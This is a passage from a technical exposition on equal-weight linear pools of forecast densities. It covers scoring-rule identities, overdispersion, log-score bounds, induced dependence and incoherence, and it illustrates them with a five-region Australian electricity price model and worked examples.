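Absolute error, which Smith and Shively used, works differently because averaging reduces it only if the outcome falls between the components' means. At a price of 70, the two components' absolute errors average 15 and the pool's is 5. At 110, both figures are 45. When a price spikes above all five regional forecasts, the ensemble's absolute error is therefore exactly the average of their five errors.

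### The CRPS

The same identity holds for whole distributions. The CRPS integrates the squared gap between $F_k(x)$ and the outcome's step function, so applying the squared-error identity at each $x$ gives

$$\text{CRPS}(F_{\text{pool}},y)=\sum_k w_k\,\text{CRPS}(F_k,y)-D_{\text{CRPS}},\qquad D_{\text{CRPS}}=\sum_{j<k}w_jw_k\int\big(F_j(x)-F_k(x)\big)^2dx .$$

The integral is the Cramér distance between two distributions. It is 14.9 dollars for models A and B, and the product of their weights is one quarter, so $D_{\text{CRPS}}$ is 3.7 dollars. In the earlier table of scores, the mixture's CRPS is lower than the average of A's and B's by this amount at all three prices. Unlike $D$, $D_{\text{CRPS}}$ also counts differences in width and shape. Two densities with the same mean but different standard deviations have a $D$ of zero and a positive $D_{\text{CRPS}}$.

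In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Krüger (2024) proves the identity for a family of scoring rules called kernel scores. These include squared error, the CRPS and the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. If the energy score were used on Smith and Shively's joint densities for five prices, the ensemble would beat the average score of its five components by an amount that depends only on the densities. Absolute error is not a kernel score. The CRPS equals absolute error for a single-number forecast, but Krüger points out that the CRPS behaves more like squared error under averaging.

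### When the mixture beats its best component

The identities imply that the mixture beats its best component exactly when the disagreement is larger than the gap between the average score and the best score. At a price of 60, models A and B have an average CRPS of 9.0 and the better one scores 6.0. The gap of 3.0 is smaller than the disagreement of 3.7, so the mixture beats both models. At a price of 70, the gap is just under 4, and the mixture narrowly loses to model B. The same condition holds when the scores and the disagreement are averaged over many forecasts.

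A good component can therefore be one that is accurate or one that differs from the others. Suppose that all $K$ components have the same expected CRPS and that every pair is the same expected distance $d$ apart. An equal-weight mixture then has an expected gain of

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\cdot\frac{K(K-1)}{2}\,d=\frac{K-1}{2K}\,d .$$

Averaging two components gains $0.25d$. Averaging five gains $0.4d$, which is 80% of the $0.5d$ upper limit for any number of components.

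Krüger shows that equal weights are the best fixed weights if the components are equally accurate and all pairs are equally far apart. When accuracy is equal, the best weights are those that maximise expected disagreement, and equal distances between pairs make those weights equal. For unbiased mean forecasts under squared error, the two assumptions mean that the errors have equal variances and equal pairwise correlations. Krüger considers equal accuracy a reasonable default when forecasters have only a short record or when the ranking of methods keeps changing.

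The regional electricity models probably violate both assumptions. For example, the Tasmanian model is unlikely to forecast Queensland prices as well as the model that uses Queensland's own supply. Equal weights could still be close to the best choice, but the theory does not guarantee it.

### The log score and its limit of log K

The log score is not a kernel score, and the gain from averaging depends on the outcome. It is never negative, because of Jensen's inequality: the logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For the densities at the outcome,

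$$\log\sum_k w_kf_k(y)\;\ge\;\sum_k w_k\log f_k(y).$$

Krüger (2012), in *Jensen's Inequality and the Success of Linear Prediction Pools*, applies this argument to the log score and two other scoring rules, and concludes that the success of pools is partly a result of the rules themselves.

A large gain over the components' average log score may mean only that one component scored very badly. At a price of 60, the mixture of A and B scores only 0.06 above the average. At 110 it scores 7.40 above, mainly because model A's score of −21.22 lowers the average to −13.13. The mixture scores −5.73 at that price, which is still worse than model B's −5.04.

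How far can the mixture fall behind the best component? Each component contributes a non-negative amount to the mixture's density, so with equal weights $f_{\text{pool}}(y)$ is at least $f_k(y)/K$ for every $k$. This includes whichever component did best on that occasion, and therefore

$$\log f_{\text{pool}}(y)\;\ge\;\log f_{\text{best}}(y)-\log K .$$

The limit is 0.69 for two components and 1.61 for five. The mixture of A and B almost reaches the two-component limit at a price of 110, where model A adds practically nothing to the density. The CRPS has no comparable limit. At 110 the mixture's CRPS is 13.5 dollars worse than model B's, and the gap would be larger if model A's mean were lower.

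The limit of $\log K$ applies to each forecast separately. If one of five models is always good and the other four give the outcome almost no density, the equal-weight average has a log score about 1.61 lower than the good model's on each forecast, or about 161 lower in total over 100 forecasts.

### Updating the weights instead

A forecaster can avoid such a growing loss by learning the weights. Bayesian updating starts with equal weights, multiplies each one by the density that its component gave to the latest outcome, and rescales them to sum to one. Zhdanov and Vovk (2009), in *Competing with Gaussian linear experts*, set out this algorithm and derive its total score by induction. The idea is a cancellation. Let $P_{k,t}$ be the product of the densities that component $k$ gave to the first $t$ outcomes, with $P_{k,0}=1$. Just before outcome $t$, component $k$ has a weight proportional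 to $P_{k,t-1}$, so the density of the mixture at that outcome is

$$f_t(y_t)=\frac{\sum_kP_{k,t}}{\sum_kP_{k,t-1}} .$$

When these fractions are multiplied over $T$ forecasts, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y_t)=\frac1K\sum_kP_{k,T}\;\ge\;\frac1K\max_kP_{k,T}.$$

Taking logarithms shows that the total log score is at most $\log K$ below that of the best single component. For five components, the shortfall is at most 1.61, regardless of the number of forecasts. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives a more general bound of $(\log K)/\gamma$, where the learning rate $\gamma$ controls how strongly each score changes the weights. Ordinary Bayesian updating has $\gamma=1$.

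van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) note in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* that the shortfall also cannot be negative, whatever the data. The product above is an average of the components' products, so it can never exceed the largest of them. Bayesian updating can therefore match but not beat the best single component over the whole period, while an equal-weight mixture can beat it.

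Suppose that two models are accurate on alternate days. On odd days the first gives the outcome a density of 1 and the second gives it 0.01, and on even days these densities are swapped. After 100 days each model has a total log score of −230. The equal-weight mixture has a density of 0.505 every day and a total of −68. Under Bayesian updating, the weights are equal at the start of each odd day, so the density that day is also 0.505. The first model then has 99% of the weight on the even day, when it is inaccurate, and the combined density falls to 0.02. The total under Bayesian updating is −230, the same as for either model alone.

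Van Erven and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real data when predicting the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. One model used only the previous character and the other used the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and gained a lead of about 40,000 bits. The other model was better from then on, but the Bayesian average kept predicting like the simpler one until about character 310,000, when the other model had made up the lead. Their solution assigns prior probabilities to sequences of models, so that the weights can switch sooner.

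Equal weights are therefore most attractive when the best component changes often and unpredictably, and least attractive when one component is persistently better. The errors Smith and Shively published do not show which case applies to the regional models.

### Why the mixture is too wide

The gains so far concern accuracy. To see what averaging does to the stated uncertainty, consider a draw $X$ from the pool, which comes from component $k$ with probability $w_k$. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of that component, the expected value of $X^2$ is $\sum_kw_k(\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2)$. Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance formula used earlier for models A and B:

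$$\sigma_{\text{pool}}^2=\sum_kw_k\sigma_k^2+\sum_kw_k\mu_k^2-\bar\mu^2=\sum_kw_k\sigma_k^2+D .$$

Disagreement thus has two opposite effects. It makes the pool's mean more accurate, and it makes the stated variance larger.

Knüppel and Krüger work out the consequence when each component's variance is unbiased, meaning that it equals the component's squared error on average over many forecasts. Let $\bar V$ be the weighted average of the components' expected variances. Taking expectations of the squared-error identity and of the variance formula gives

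$$\mathrm E\big[(Y-\bar\mu)^2\big]=\bar V-\mathrm E[D],\qquad \mathrm E\big[\sigma_{\text{pool}}^2\big]=\bar V+\mathrm E[D].$$

The pool's variance is too large by $2\,\mathrm E[D]$. The proof assumes that the weights are fixed, but it does not require normal distributions, and the components may depend on each other in any way.

Five components illustrate the size of the effect. Each has an error variance of 1 and correctly states a variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average error is the sum of five variances and 20 covariances, divided by 25:

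$$\frac{5\times1+20\times0.5}{25}=0.6 .$$

The average squared error is 1, so the expected disagreement is $1-0.6=0.4$. The mixture's average variance is $1+0.4=1.4$, but the correct figure is 0.6. The gap of 0.8 is twice the disagreement. If the mixture is roughly normal, its central 80% interval contains about 95% of the outcomes.

The problem is worst when the errors are least correlated, which is also when averaging improves the mean the most. The table gives the results for five components with an error variance of 1.

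| Correlation between errors | Expected disagreement | Actual error variance of the averaged mean | Variance the mixture states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mixture can have excess variance even when every component is correct. In an example from Krüger, the outcome is $X_1+X_2+X_3$ plus noise, where the $X$ values are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise variance is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and all three forecasters know which. Each forecaster sees only one of the $X$ values, a different one in each case, and states the correct distribution given that value. These distributions have an average variance of 3.5. Their equal-weight mixture has an average variance of 4.17, but its mean has an expected squared error of only 2.83. Models that condition on supply in different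 regions can also disagree because they use different information.

A mixture that is too wide can still be more accurate than its components. If the densities and errors in the five-component example are normal, each component has an expected CRPS of 0.564 and the mixture has 0.463, which is 18% better. A normal density with the same mean and the correct variance of 0.6 would have 0.437. Most of the improvement comes from the better mean, and the excess width offsets some of it. Several rules for combining densities are designed to reduce this loss by narrowing the result.

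Krüger extends the variance result to all kernel scores. A distribution's implied CRPS is the score it would get on average if outcomes were drawn from it. When the components' implied scores are right on average, the pool's implied score is too high by $2\,\mathrm E[D_{\text{CRPS}}]$. In the five-component example, the mixture's implied CRPS is 0.666 and its actual CRPS is 0.463.

### The same result from the PIT

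Variance captures only one aspect of a forecast's width. Gneiting and Ranjan prove a similar result, their Theorem 3.1, for dispersion as measured by the PIT. The pool's cumulative probability at the outcome is the weighted average of the components' cumulative probabilities, so its PIT, $Z$, is the weighted average of their PITs, $Z_k$. It follows that

$$\operatorname{var}(Z)=\sum_j\sum_kw_jw_k\operatorname{cov}(Z_j,Z_k)\;\le\;\max_k\operatorname{var}(Z_k),$$

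because a covariance cannot exceed the larger of the two variances. A smaller PIT variance means a more dispersed forecast. The pool is therefore at least as dispersed as its least dispersed component.

To make the inequality strict, Gneiting and Ranjan also assume that the components sometimes differ, all weights are positive, and each component's PIT can take values throughout the range from 0 to 1. The two sides could be equal only if all the PITs were perfectly correlated. Perfectly correlated PITs that cover the same range are identical, which the first condition rules out. So if every component's PIT has a variance of 1/12, the pool's PIT has a lower variance, which means the pool is overdispersed.

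In the five-component example with normal densities and errors, each PIT has a variance of 0.083 and each pair of PITs has a covariance of 0.040. The mixture's PIT variance is therefore $0.2\times0.083+0.8\times0.040=0.049$. Its histogram would have a clear hump in the middle, even though each component's histogram is flat.

Hora's *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* (2004) had already shown that linear combinations of calibrated distributions can only reduce calibration. According to Gneiting and Ranjan, Hora's proof used Fourier analysis and applied to two densities. Their theorem covers any number of components, includes forecasts of counts and other discrete quantities, and shows that the combined forecast always errs by being too wide. It also assumes less about the components, which need the right PIT variance and range but not a completely flat histogram.

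### When the extra width helps

The theorem only compares the pool with its least dispersed component, so it allows averaging to improve calibration when the components are too narrow. The variance formulas show how narrow they must be. Suppose that the components' error variance is $s$ on average but they state only $s-u$, so they understate it by $u$. The pool states $s-u+\mathrm E[D]$, while its mean has an error variance of $s-\mathrm E[D]$. The difference between stated and actual variance is

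$$-u\ \text{ for the components},\qquad 2\,\mathrm E[D]-u\ \text{ for the pool}.$$

Averaging narrows the gap between stated and actual variance only if the components understate their variance by more than the expected disagreement ($u > \mathrm E[D]$). If they understate it by twice that amount, the pool's variance is correct. If they understate it by even more, the pool is still too narrow.

In the five-component example, the expected disagreement is 0.4 and the averaged mean has an error variance of 0.6:

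| Variance each component states (actual: 1) | Component's gap | Variance the mixture states (actual: 0.6) | Mixture's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.4 | +0.8 |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.1 | +0.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Components that are slightly too narrow produce a mixture that is too wide by a larger amount. So knowing that the components are overconfident is not enough to conclude that averaging will fix the problem.

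Human experts may often be overconfident enough for averaging to improve calibration. Hora used data from training exercises and found that equal-weight averages of overconfident experts could be better calibrated than the individuals. Calibration improved rapidly from one expert to five or six and only modestly after that. A possible explanation from the formulas is that, if all errors have the same variance and pairwise correlation, expected disagreement among $K$ components is proportional to $1-1/K$. It therefore reaches 80% of its maximum with five components and 83% with six.

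People tend to underestimate uncertainty, but Knüppel and Krüger expect statistical models to have roughly the right variance, because fitting a model usually includes estimating the size of its errors. They make an exception for structural breaks, when conditions change after the fitting period. This exception could matter for Smith and Shively's models, whose data included only three weeks of summer prices at the first forecast dates. The extra width from averaging may have helped if the models were much too narrow for the price spikes that followed, but if they were well calibrated, the ensemble must have been too wide.

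### Does disagreement signal uncertainty?

The extra variance might be useful even if it is too large on average. If the components disagreed most just before large errors, the mixture would be wider when uncertainty was higher. Economists have often used disagreement between forecasters to measure uncertainty for this reason.

Knüppel and Krüger prove that disagreement and the squared error of the pool's mean are uncorrelated if the components' means and the outcome are jointly normal, the means are unbiased, and the weights minimise the expected squared error of the combined mean. Their proof uses matrix algebra, but a shorter argument gives the same result. If the pool's error were correlated with the difference between two components' means, the forecaster could lower the expected squared error by moving some weight from one to the other. With the best weights, the error is therefore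 uncorrelated with every such difference, and under joint normality this makes it independent of them. Disagreement depends only on these differences, so it is independent of the squared error too.

For example, two forecasters predict $X_1+X_2+U$, where $X_1$, $X_2$ and $U$ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster sees $X_1$, the other sees $X_2$, and each uses that value as the mean of their forecast. If both values are 3, the forecasters agree on a mean of 3, although the expected outcome given both values is 6. If the values are 3 and −3, they disagree, but the average of their means is 0, which differs from the outcome only by $U$. Knüppel and Krüger's *Online Appendix for ‘Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool’* (2021) proves that disagreement and squared error are independent in this example when the weights are equal.

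Disagreement becomes informative about squared error when the weights are not the best ones. In the two-forecaster example, giving one forecaster 80% of the weight creates a correlation of 0.11 between disagreement and squared error. The correlation can be much stronger if the components differ in quality. Suppose one of two models is always exactly right and the other is wrong by $\delta$. The equal-weight mean is wrong by $\delta/2$, and both its squared error and the disagreement are $\delta^2/4$. Disagreement predicts the squared error perfectly, but only because the mean gives half the weight to a bad model. If the regional electricity models differ in accuracy, disagreement between them may be informative for the same reason.

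The result can also fail if the distributions are not normal. In simulations with heavier-tailed distributions, Knüppel and Krüger found some correlation even with the best weights. Electricity prices have rare, extreme spikes, so their distribution is far from normal.

Another exception arises when the outcome's volatility changes over time. Forecasts may then spread out in volatile periods, when errors are also larger, but Knüppel and Krüger point out that this disagreement may add no information beyond the components' own variances. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI forecasts of asset prices. Across 928 outcomes, the AI advisors disagreed more about assets with volatile past prices, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.69. But disagreement added almost nothing to historical volatility as a predictor of error size. In a regression that included both,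 volatility had a coefficient of 0.358, while disagreement had one of 0.006, with an interval from −0.072 to 0.079.

Changes in the quality of information can link dispersion more directly to forecast error variance. In the model of *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (2023), people receive private signals with individual noise. When that noise becomes more variable, their information becomes more dispersed and the variance of the forecast error rises.

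Old information has the opposite effect. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a "stale-consensus effect", in which forecasters agree more as their information ages because their forecasts move towards the same long-run mean. Suppose a quantity has a long-run mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each hour it keeps 90% of its previous value and receives a random shock. One forecaster last observed it an hour ago and another two hours ago. The better-informed forecaster has an error variance of 0.19, and the expected disagreement between the two is 0.038. If their observations are instead 10 and 11 hours old, that error variance rises to 0.88 and the expected disagreement falls to 0.006.

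## What theory says is lost when the components disagree

An equal-weight mixture keeps each component's whole density, scaled by its weight, but its mean, variance and central interval can hide almost all of the disagreement between the components. No summary of the mixture can provide a price forecast given supply in all five regions at once, because none of the five regional electricity models makes such a forecast and averaging them doesn't produce one.

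### A mean that neither component supports

Suppose one model's predictive density is $N(0,1)$ and another's is $N(6,1)$. Their equal-weight mixture has a mean of 3, which is three standard deviations from the mean of either model. The mixture's density at 3 is only 1/45 of its density at 0 or 6. Its variance is 10, of which 1 is the average variance of the components and 9 comes from the disagreement between their means. A single normal density, $N(3,10)$, has the same mean and variance but is a very different forecast because its density is highest at 3.

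| | Equal-weight mixture | $N(3,10)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | 10 | 10 |
| Central 80% interval | −0.84 to 6.84 | −1.05 to 7.05 |
| Most likely values | near 0 and near 6 | 3 |
| Probability of a value between 2 and 4 | 2.3% | 24.8% |

A user who received only the mean and the 80% interval could hardly tell the two forecasts apart. The forecaster could instead report the smallest set of values with 80% probability. For the mixture, this set has two parts, from −1.28 to 1.28 and from 4.72 to 7.28. Their combined width is 5.1, compared with 7.7 for the central interval.

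The median is also 3, and it is unstable because little probability lies near it. Changing the weights from 50% each to 52% and 48% moves the median to 1.77 but the mean only to 2.88.

Even the full density does not show where its two peaks come from. Suppose that both models instead issue the same two-peaked density, with half of the probability around 0 and half around 6, perhaps because a transmission line may or may not fill up. The mixture is the same as before, but the disagreement is now zero. In the original case, each model concentrated its probability around a different value, so it would have been worth finding out which model was wrong. To distinguish these cases, a user needs the separate components, or at least the disagreement alongside the total variance.

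### When a second peak appears

Two normal densities with equal variances and equal weights produce two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, credit the condition to de Helguero. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition* (2016) gives a short proof. Put the means at $-a$ and $a$, with standard deviations of 1. By symmetry the slope of the mixture's density $g$ is zero at the midpoint, and the second derivative there is

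$$g''(0)=(a^2-1)\,\varphi(a),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. If $a$ is greater than 1, this is positive, so the midpoint is a local minimum with a peak on either side.

A component with less weight has to be further away to produce its own peak. For a weight of 0.2, as when four of five equally weighted models agree exactly and the fifth differs, *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) puts the change from one peak to two at a separation of about three standard deviations. Unequal variances also affect whether a second peak appears. Models A and B from the earlier example have means of 50 and 80 dollars, but their mixture has a single peak near 51 and only a shoulder near 80.

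With more components, a wide disagreement may not show in the mixture's shape, so a single peak is weak evidence that the models agree. For example, suppose five normal densities have standard deviations of 1 and means of 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6. The outer two are six standard deviations apart, yet the mixture has one peak, at 3, and its density stays within 3% of that height from 1 to 5.

For joint densities of several prices, the two-standard-deviation rule still holds if the components have equal weights and the same covariance matrix, with distance measured in standardised units. If the covariance matrices differ, two components can produce more than two peaks. In an example from Ray and Lindsay, one component has its mean at (0, 0) and a much smaller variance for the second quantity than for the first. The other has its mean at (1, 1) and a smaller variance for the first. Their mixture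 has three peaks. The highest is near (0.95, 0.05), where each quantity is close to its mean in the component with the smaller variance for that quantity.

### Dependence that no component contains

Disagreement adds covariance between prices, as in the earlier example of two states, and the effect can be large. Suppose that two components forecast prices in two regions. Within each component the prices are independent with a variance of 1, and the means are (0, 0) in one and (6, 6) in the other. The mixture's covariance is

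$$\operatorname{cov}_{\text{pool}}(Y_1,Y_2)=\sum_kw_k\operatorname{cov}_k(Y_1,Y_2)+\sum_kw_k(\mu_{k,1}-\bar\mu_1)(\mu_{k,2}-\bar\mu_2).$$

The first sum is zero and the second is $\tfrac12(-3)(-3)+\tfrac12(3)(3)=9$. Each price has a variance of 10, so the correlation is 0.9. If the means were (0, 6) and (6, 0), the correlation would be −0.9.

This correlation is reasonable for someone who does not know which component to trust. If the first price is close to 6, the second component is probably right, and the second price is probably close to 6 as well. But the correlation reflects uncertainty about the models, and it can arise even if nothing in the market links the two prices. For example, a trader who has to buy one unit in the first region might sell 0.9 units in the second to reduce the risk. Under the mixture, this hedge reduces the variance of the net cost from 10 to 1.9. If the first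 component is right, however, the two prices are unrelated and the hedge raises the variance from 1 to 1.81.

Philosophers have argued about the same effect for the probabilities of events. Suppose two forecasters both regard price spikes in New South Wales and Victoria as independent. One gives each spike a probability of 20% and the other gives each 80%, so their probabilities of both spikes are 4% and 64%. Under the equal-weight average, each spike has a probability of 50% and both spikes together have a probability of 34%. Independence would require 25%, so the spikes are dependent under the average even though both forecasters regard them as independent.

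Laddaga argued in 1977 that this was a serious defect, because theory usually determines which events people treat as independent. Lehrer and Wagner replied in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue* (1983). They considered rules in which the group's probability for an event depends only on the individuals' probabilities for that event. They showed that, given one further condition, any such rule that always preserves shared independence must be "dictatorial", meaning that it adopts one person's probabilities and ignores everyone else's. Preserving independence is therefore too strong a requirement to count against averaging in particular. The dependence that averaging induces can still mislead if the forecasters have good physical reasons to believe that two events are unrelated.

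### Drawing whole price paths

The rule that all five regional prices in a draw must come from the same component also applies to prices in successive hours. Picking a new component for every hour gives the right density for each hour but the wrong distribution of price paths.

Suppose one component has a mean of 0 in every hour of a day, the other has a mean of 6, and both have independent hourly errors with a standard deviation of 1.

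| | One component for the whole day | New component every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance in any one hour | 3 and 10 | 3 and 10 |
| Standard deviation of the day's average price | 3.0 | 0.65 |
| Chance that the day's average is between 2 and 4 | almost 0 | 88% |
| Average size of the change from one hour to the next | 1.1 | 3.6 |

A retailer buying power for the whole day would greatly underestimate its risk if it used the second method, because the high and low hours cancel out. A battery owner, who buys in cheap hours and sells in expensive ones, would expect profits that neither model predicts. Checking the forecasts one hour at a time would not reveal the mistake, because the hourly densities are identical, and so are the PIT values, CRPS and log scores.

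Smith and Shively simulate each supply model forward through all the hours, so each path stays within one model. Their accuracy test used only the means, so it could not have detected a mistake in this step.

Drawing whole paths assumes that the same component is right all day. If the best component changes between morning and evening, the day's average is less uncertain than in the first column but more uncertain than in the second.

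### Five partial forecasts do not make a full one

According to Gneiting and Ranjan, forecasters would ideally combine their information rather than their distributions, and issue the distribution of the outcome given everything any of them knows. An invented example shows how far a mixture can be from this ideal. The price is 60 dollars plus five regional supply effects plus noise. The effects and the noise are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Model 1 is given only the first region's effect, model 2 only the second's, and so on.

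On one hot evening, supply is short in every region and each effect is +20. Every model issues a normal density with mean 80 and variance 500, which comes from noise and the four effects missing from its data. The mixture is the same density, and the disagreement is zero. Given all five effects, the mean is 160 and the standard deviation is 10. Under the mixture, a price of 160 or more has a probability below 1 in 5,000. The mixture is far too low despite the zero disagreement, because its mean includes only a fifth of each regional effect.

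The loss is smaller if the effects tend to move together, because each model can then use its own region's effect to predict the others. If every pair of effects had a correlation of 0.5, each model would predict +10 for the other four effects and forecast a mean of 120. Smith and Shively's regressions may capture some of this, since hot weather raises demand in several regions at once. But a model fitted to such days may forecast poorly when an event affects only one region.

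Forecasters often can't combine their information. Gneiting and Ranjan quote Dawid and colleagues, who list as reasons the amount of data, company confidentiality and experts' inability to explain what their intuitions are based on. None of these obstacles applied to Smith and Shively, because they had the supply data for all five regions. To combine the data, however, they would still have had to estimate the effects of five related variables at once.

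When only the densities are available, the best forecast is the distribution of the outcome given those densities. Gneiting and Ranjan call a combination rule coherent if it gives this distribution in at least one setting where each component is ideal for its own information and the components sometimes differ. They show that no linear pool with positive weights is coherent. Gallow's *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* describes a similar conflict for someone who trusts each of two weather forecasters and wants to average their forecasts when they differ.

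For equal weights, a short argument shows why. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two forecasters' probabilities of rain. Suppose that the chance of rain given $p$ alone is $p$, the chance given $q$ alone is $q$, and the chance given both is $(p+q)/2$. Averaging the last of these over all the cases with the same $p$ gives

$$p=\tfrac12\big(p+\mathrm E[q\mid p]\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm E[q\mid p]=p .$$

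By the same argument, $\mathrm E[p\mid q]=q$. Then $\mathrm E[pq]$ equals both $\mathrm E[p^2]$ and $\mathrm E[q^2]$, so $\mathrm E[(p-q)^2]=0$. The forecasters can therefore differ only if at least one of the three assumptions is false.

Averaging also fails to combine the strength of two pieces of evidence that support each other. Suppose two forecasters start from a 50% chance of a price spike. Each then sees a separate clue that is four times as likely before a spike as otherwise, which raises both probabilities to 80%. If the clues are independent given the outcome, together they favour a spike by 16 to 1, and the probability should be 94%. Any linear pool gives 80%. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, derive a rule for this situation that multiplies the forecasters' densities and divides out their shared starting density, so that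 it counts only once. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* also gives the optimal pool for such independent data, and the best linear weights for dependent data.

Gneiting and Ranjan do not treat incoherence as a decisive objection in practice, because real forecasts are hardly ever ideal. A rule may combine flawed forecasts well even if it would be wrong for ideal ones.

### A turbine failure in Victoria

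An event in one region shows what this loss could mean for the electricity models. Smith and Shively estimate the effect of losing a 560-megawatt-hour steam turbine at Victoria's Loy Yang A power station at 8:00 on 30 June 2010. Victorian supply at the time was already higher than in about 98% of half-hours. They shift the Victorian supply curve left by 560 megawatt-hours, so each level of output now costs what an output 560 megawatt-hours higher cost before. Total Victorian output and the flows between regions stay the same, so more expensive Victorian plants replace the lost power.

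The middle column of the table gives Smith and Shively's estimates from the Victorian supply model. The last column is only an illustration, which they did not calculate. It divides each increase by five, assuming that the other four models do not respond.

| Region | Rise in expected price, Victorian model ($/MWh) | Rise in the mixture if the other models do not respond ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 194.70 | 38.94 |
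| South Australia | 32.74 | 6.55 |
| Victoria | 5.07 | 1.01 |
| Tasmania | 1.85 | 0.37 |
| Queensland | 1.28 | 0.26 |

Under Smith and Shively's assumptions, the other four models would not respond at first, because none of them contains the Victorian supply curve and their inputs stay the same. After a real failure, those inputs would probably change. For example, generators in New South Wales might produce more to replace the lost power, and the New South Wales model would then forecast higher prices. From the next half-hour, all five models would also have the higher prices in their history, and the copula would carry them forward. Lower exports from Victoria could instead reduce the forecast prices, because the regressions never allow a smaller flow to raise the expected price.

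The rise in the mixture's mean also depends on the number of models. With ten models instead of five, and no response from the other nine, the same failure would produce an increase of 19.47 dollars for New South Wales.

The full mixture retains more of the Victorian model's forecast. If the five models had the same expected price before the failure, their disagreement afterwards would add $0.2\times0.8\times194.70^2$, or about 6,065, to the mixture's variance, which on its own corresponds to a standard deviation of 78 dollars. One in five simulated paths would come from a model whose expected price had risen by 195 dollars. Someone who received only the mean would see a rise of 39 dollars.

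It is unclear which of the two figures is closer to the truth. The Victorian model's increase for New South Wales is 38 times its increase for Victoria, where the turbine is, because the model estimates a separate Victorian supply curve for each region's price. The curve for New South Wales prices turns sharply upwards at about 8 gigawatt-hours, a lower level than for the other regions, and the shift takes supply past that point, from 7.85 to the equivalent of 8.41. Averaging removes most of the resulting increase, which corrects an error if the early kink is an accident of the estimation but loses a useful warning if prices in New South Wales really are that sensitive.

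### Averaging curves that bend in different places

Averaging also hides disagreement in Smith and Shively's plotted supply curves, each of which is the mean of five separate estimates.

In an invented example, five estimated curves are each flat at 20 dollars up to a kink and then rise by 100 dollars for every extra 0.25 gigawatt-hours. The kinks are at 8, 8.25, 8.5, 8.75 and 9 gigawatt-hours, and the true curve has its kink at 8.5.

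| Supply (GWh) | 8.00 | 8.25 | 8.50 | 8.75 | 9.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price on the true curve ($) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| Price on the averaged curve ($) | 20 | 40 | 80 | 140 | 220 |

The averaged curve starts to rise at the lowest kink and reaches its full slope only at the highest, so it replaces an abrupt change with a gradual one even though the estimated kinks are correct on average. At 8.5 gigawatt-hours, three of the curves give 20 dollars and the other two give 120 and 220. The average is 80 dollars, which none of the curves gives. A mixture of five narrow densities around these prices would still show the three separate prices.

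Smith and Shively point out that the kink in their averaged Victorian curve is close to the state's 8.8 gigawatts of coal and hydroelectric capacity. This supports the averaged curve as a description of Victorian generation, but it does not help explain the New South Wales result, which comes from a single curve with a kink at about 8.

### Fixed weights and new evidence

Fixed weights can also conflict with how Bayesian forecasters learn. Madansky introduced the issue in 1964 in *Externally Bayesian Groups*, proposing that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, ask whether experts should combine their opinions before or after they learn the result of an experiment. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if the order makes no difference.

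The equal-weight mixture fails this test. Suppose two models give probabilities of 10% and 50% that a transmission line is full, and new data arrive that are four times as likely if the line is full as if it is not. Updating each model first gives 30.8% and 80%, which average 55.4%. Averaging first gives 30%, which updates to 63.2%.

The results differ because Bayesian updating of the mixture also changes the weights. The second model gave the data a higher probability, so its weight rises from 50% to 66%. A forecaster who resets the weights to 50% ignores this evidence about the models. Smith and Shively's ensemble does this on every forecast date. All five models use the latest prices, but their weights remain at 1/5 however well each one predicted those prices.

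*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) shows that, under regularity conditions, only the logarithmic pool passes the test. This rule takes a weighted geometric average of the densities and rescales it so that the total probability is one. In the example, the models' odds that the line is full are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, which have a geometric average of 1 to 3. The new data multiply these odds by four, so the probability that the line is full becomes 57.1%, whether the models are pooled before or after the update.

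The test matters less for the regional models than it may seem, because it concerns evidence that everyone shares, which *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity* (Wagner, 2010) calls "jointly perceived new evidence". *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out that the property being tested does not apply when models use distinct data. The five electricity models share the price history, but each uses supply data from a different region. Failing the test also does not prove that fixed weights forecast badly. In the earlier example of two models that were accurate on alternate days, fixed equal weights did far better than Bayesian updating.

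### The defence from consistent marginals

Unlike logarithmic pools, linear pools have an advantage that *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes as the marginalization property. A forecaster gets the same probability for an event whether they combine the full distributions first or combine only the probabilities of that event. For the electricity models, averaging the five joint densities and then looking only at Victoria gives the same result as averaging the five densities for the Victorian price. A retailer in Victoria and a trader active in all five regions would therefore have consistent forecasts.

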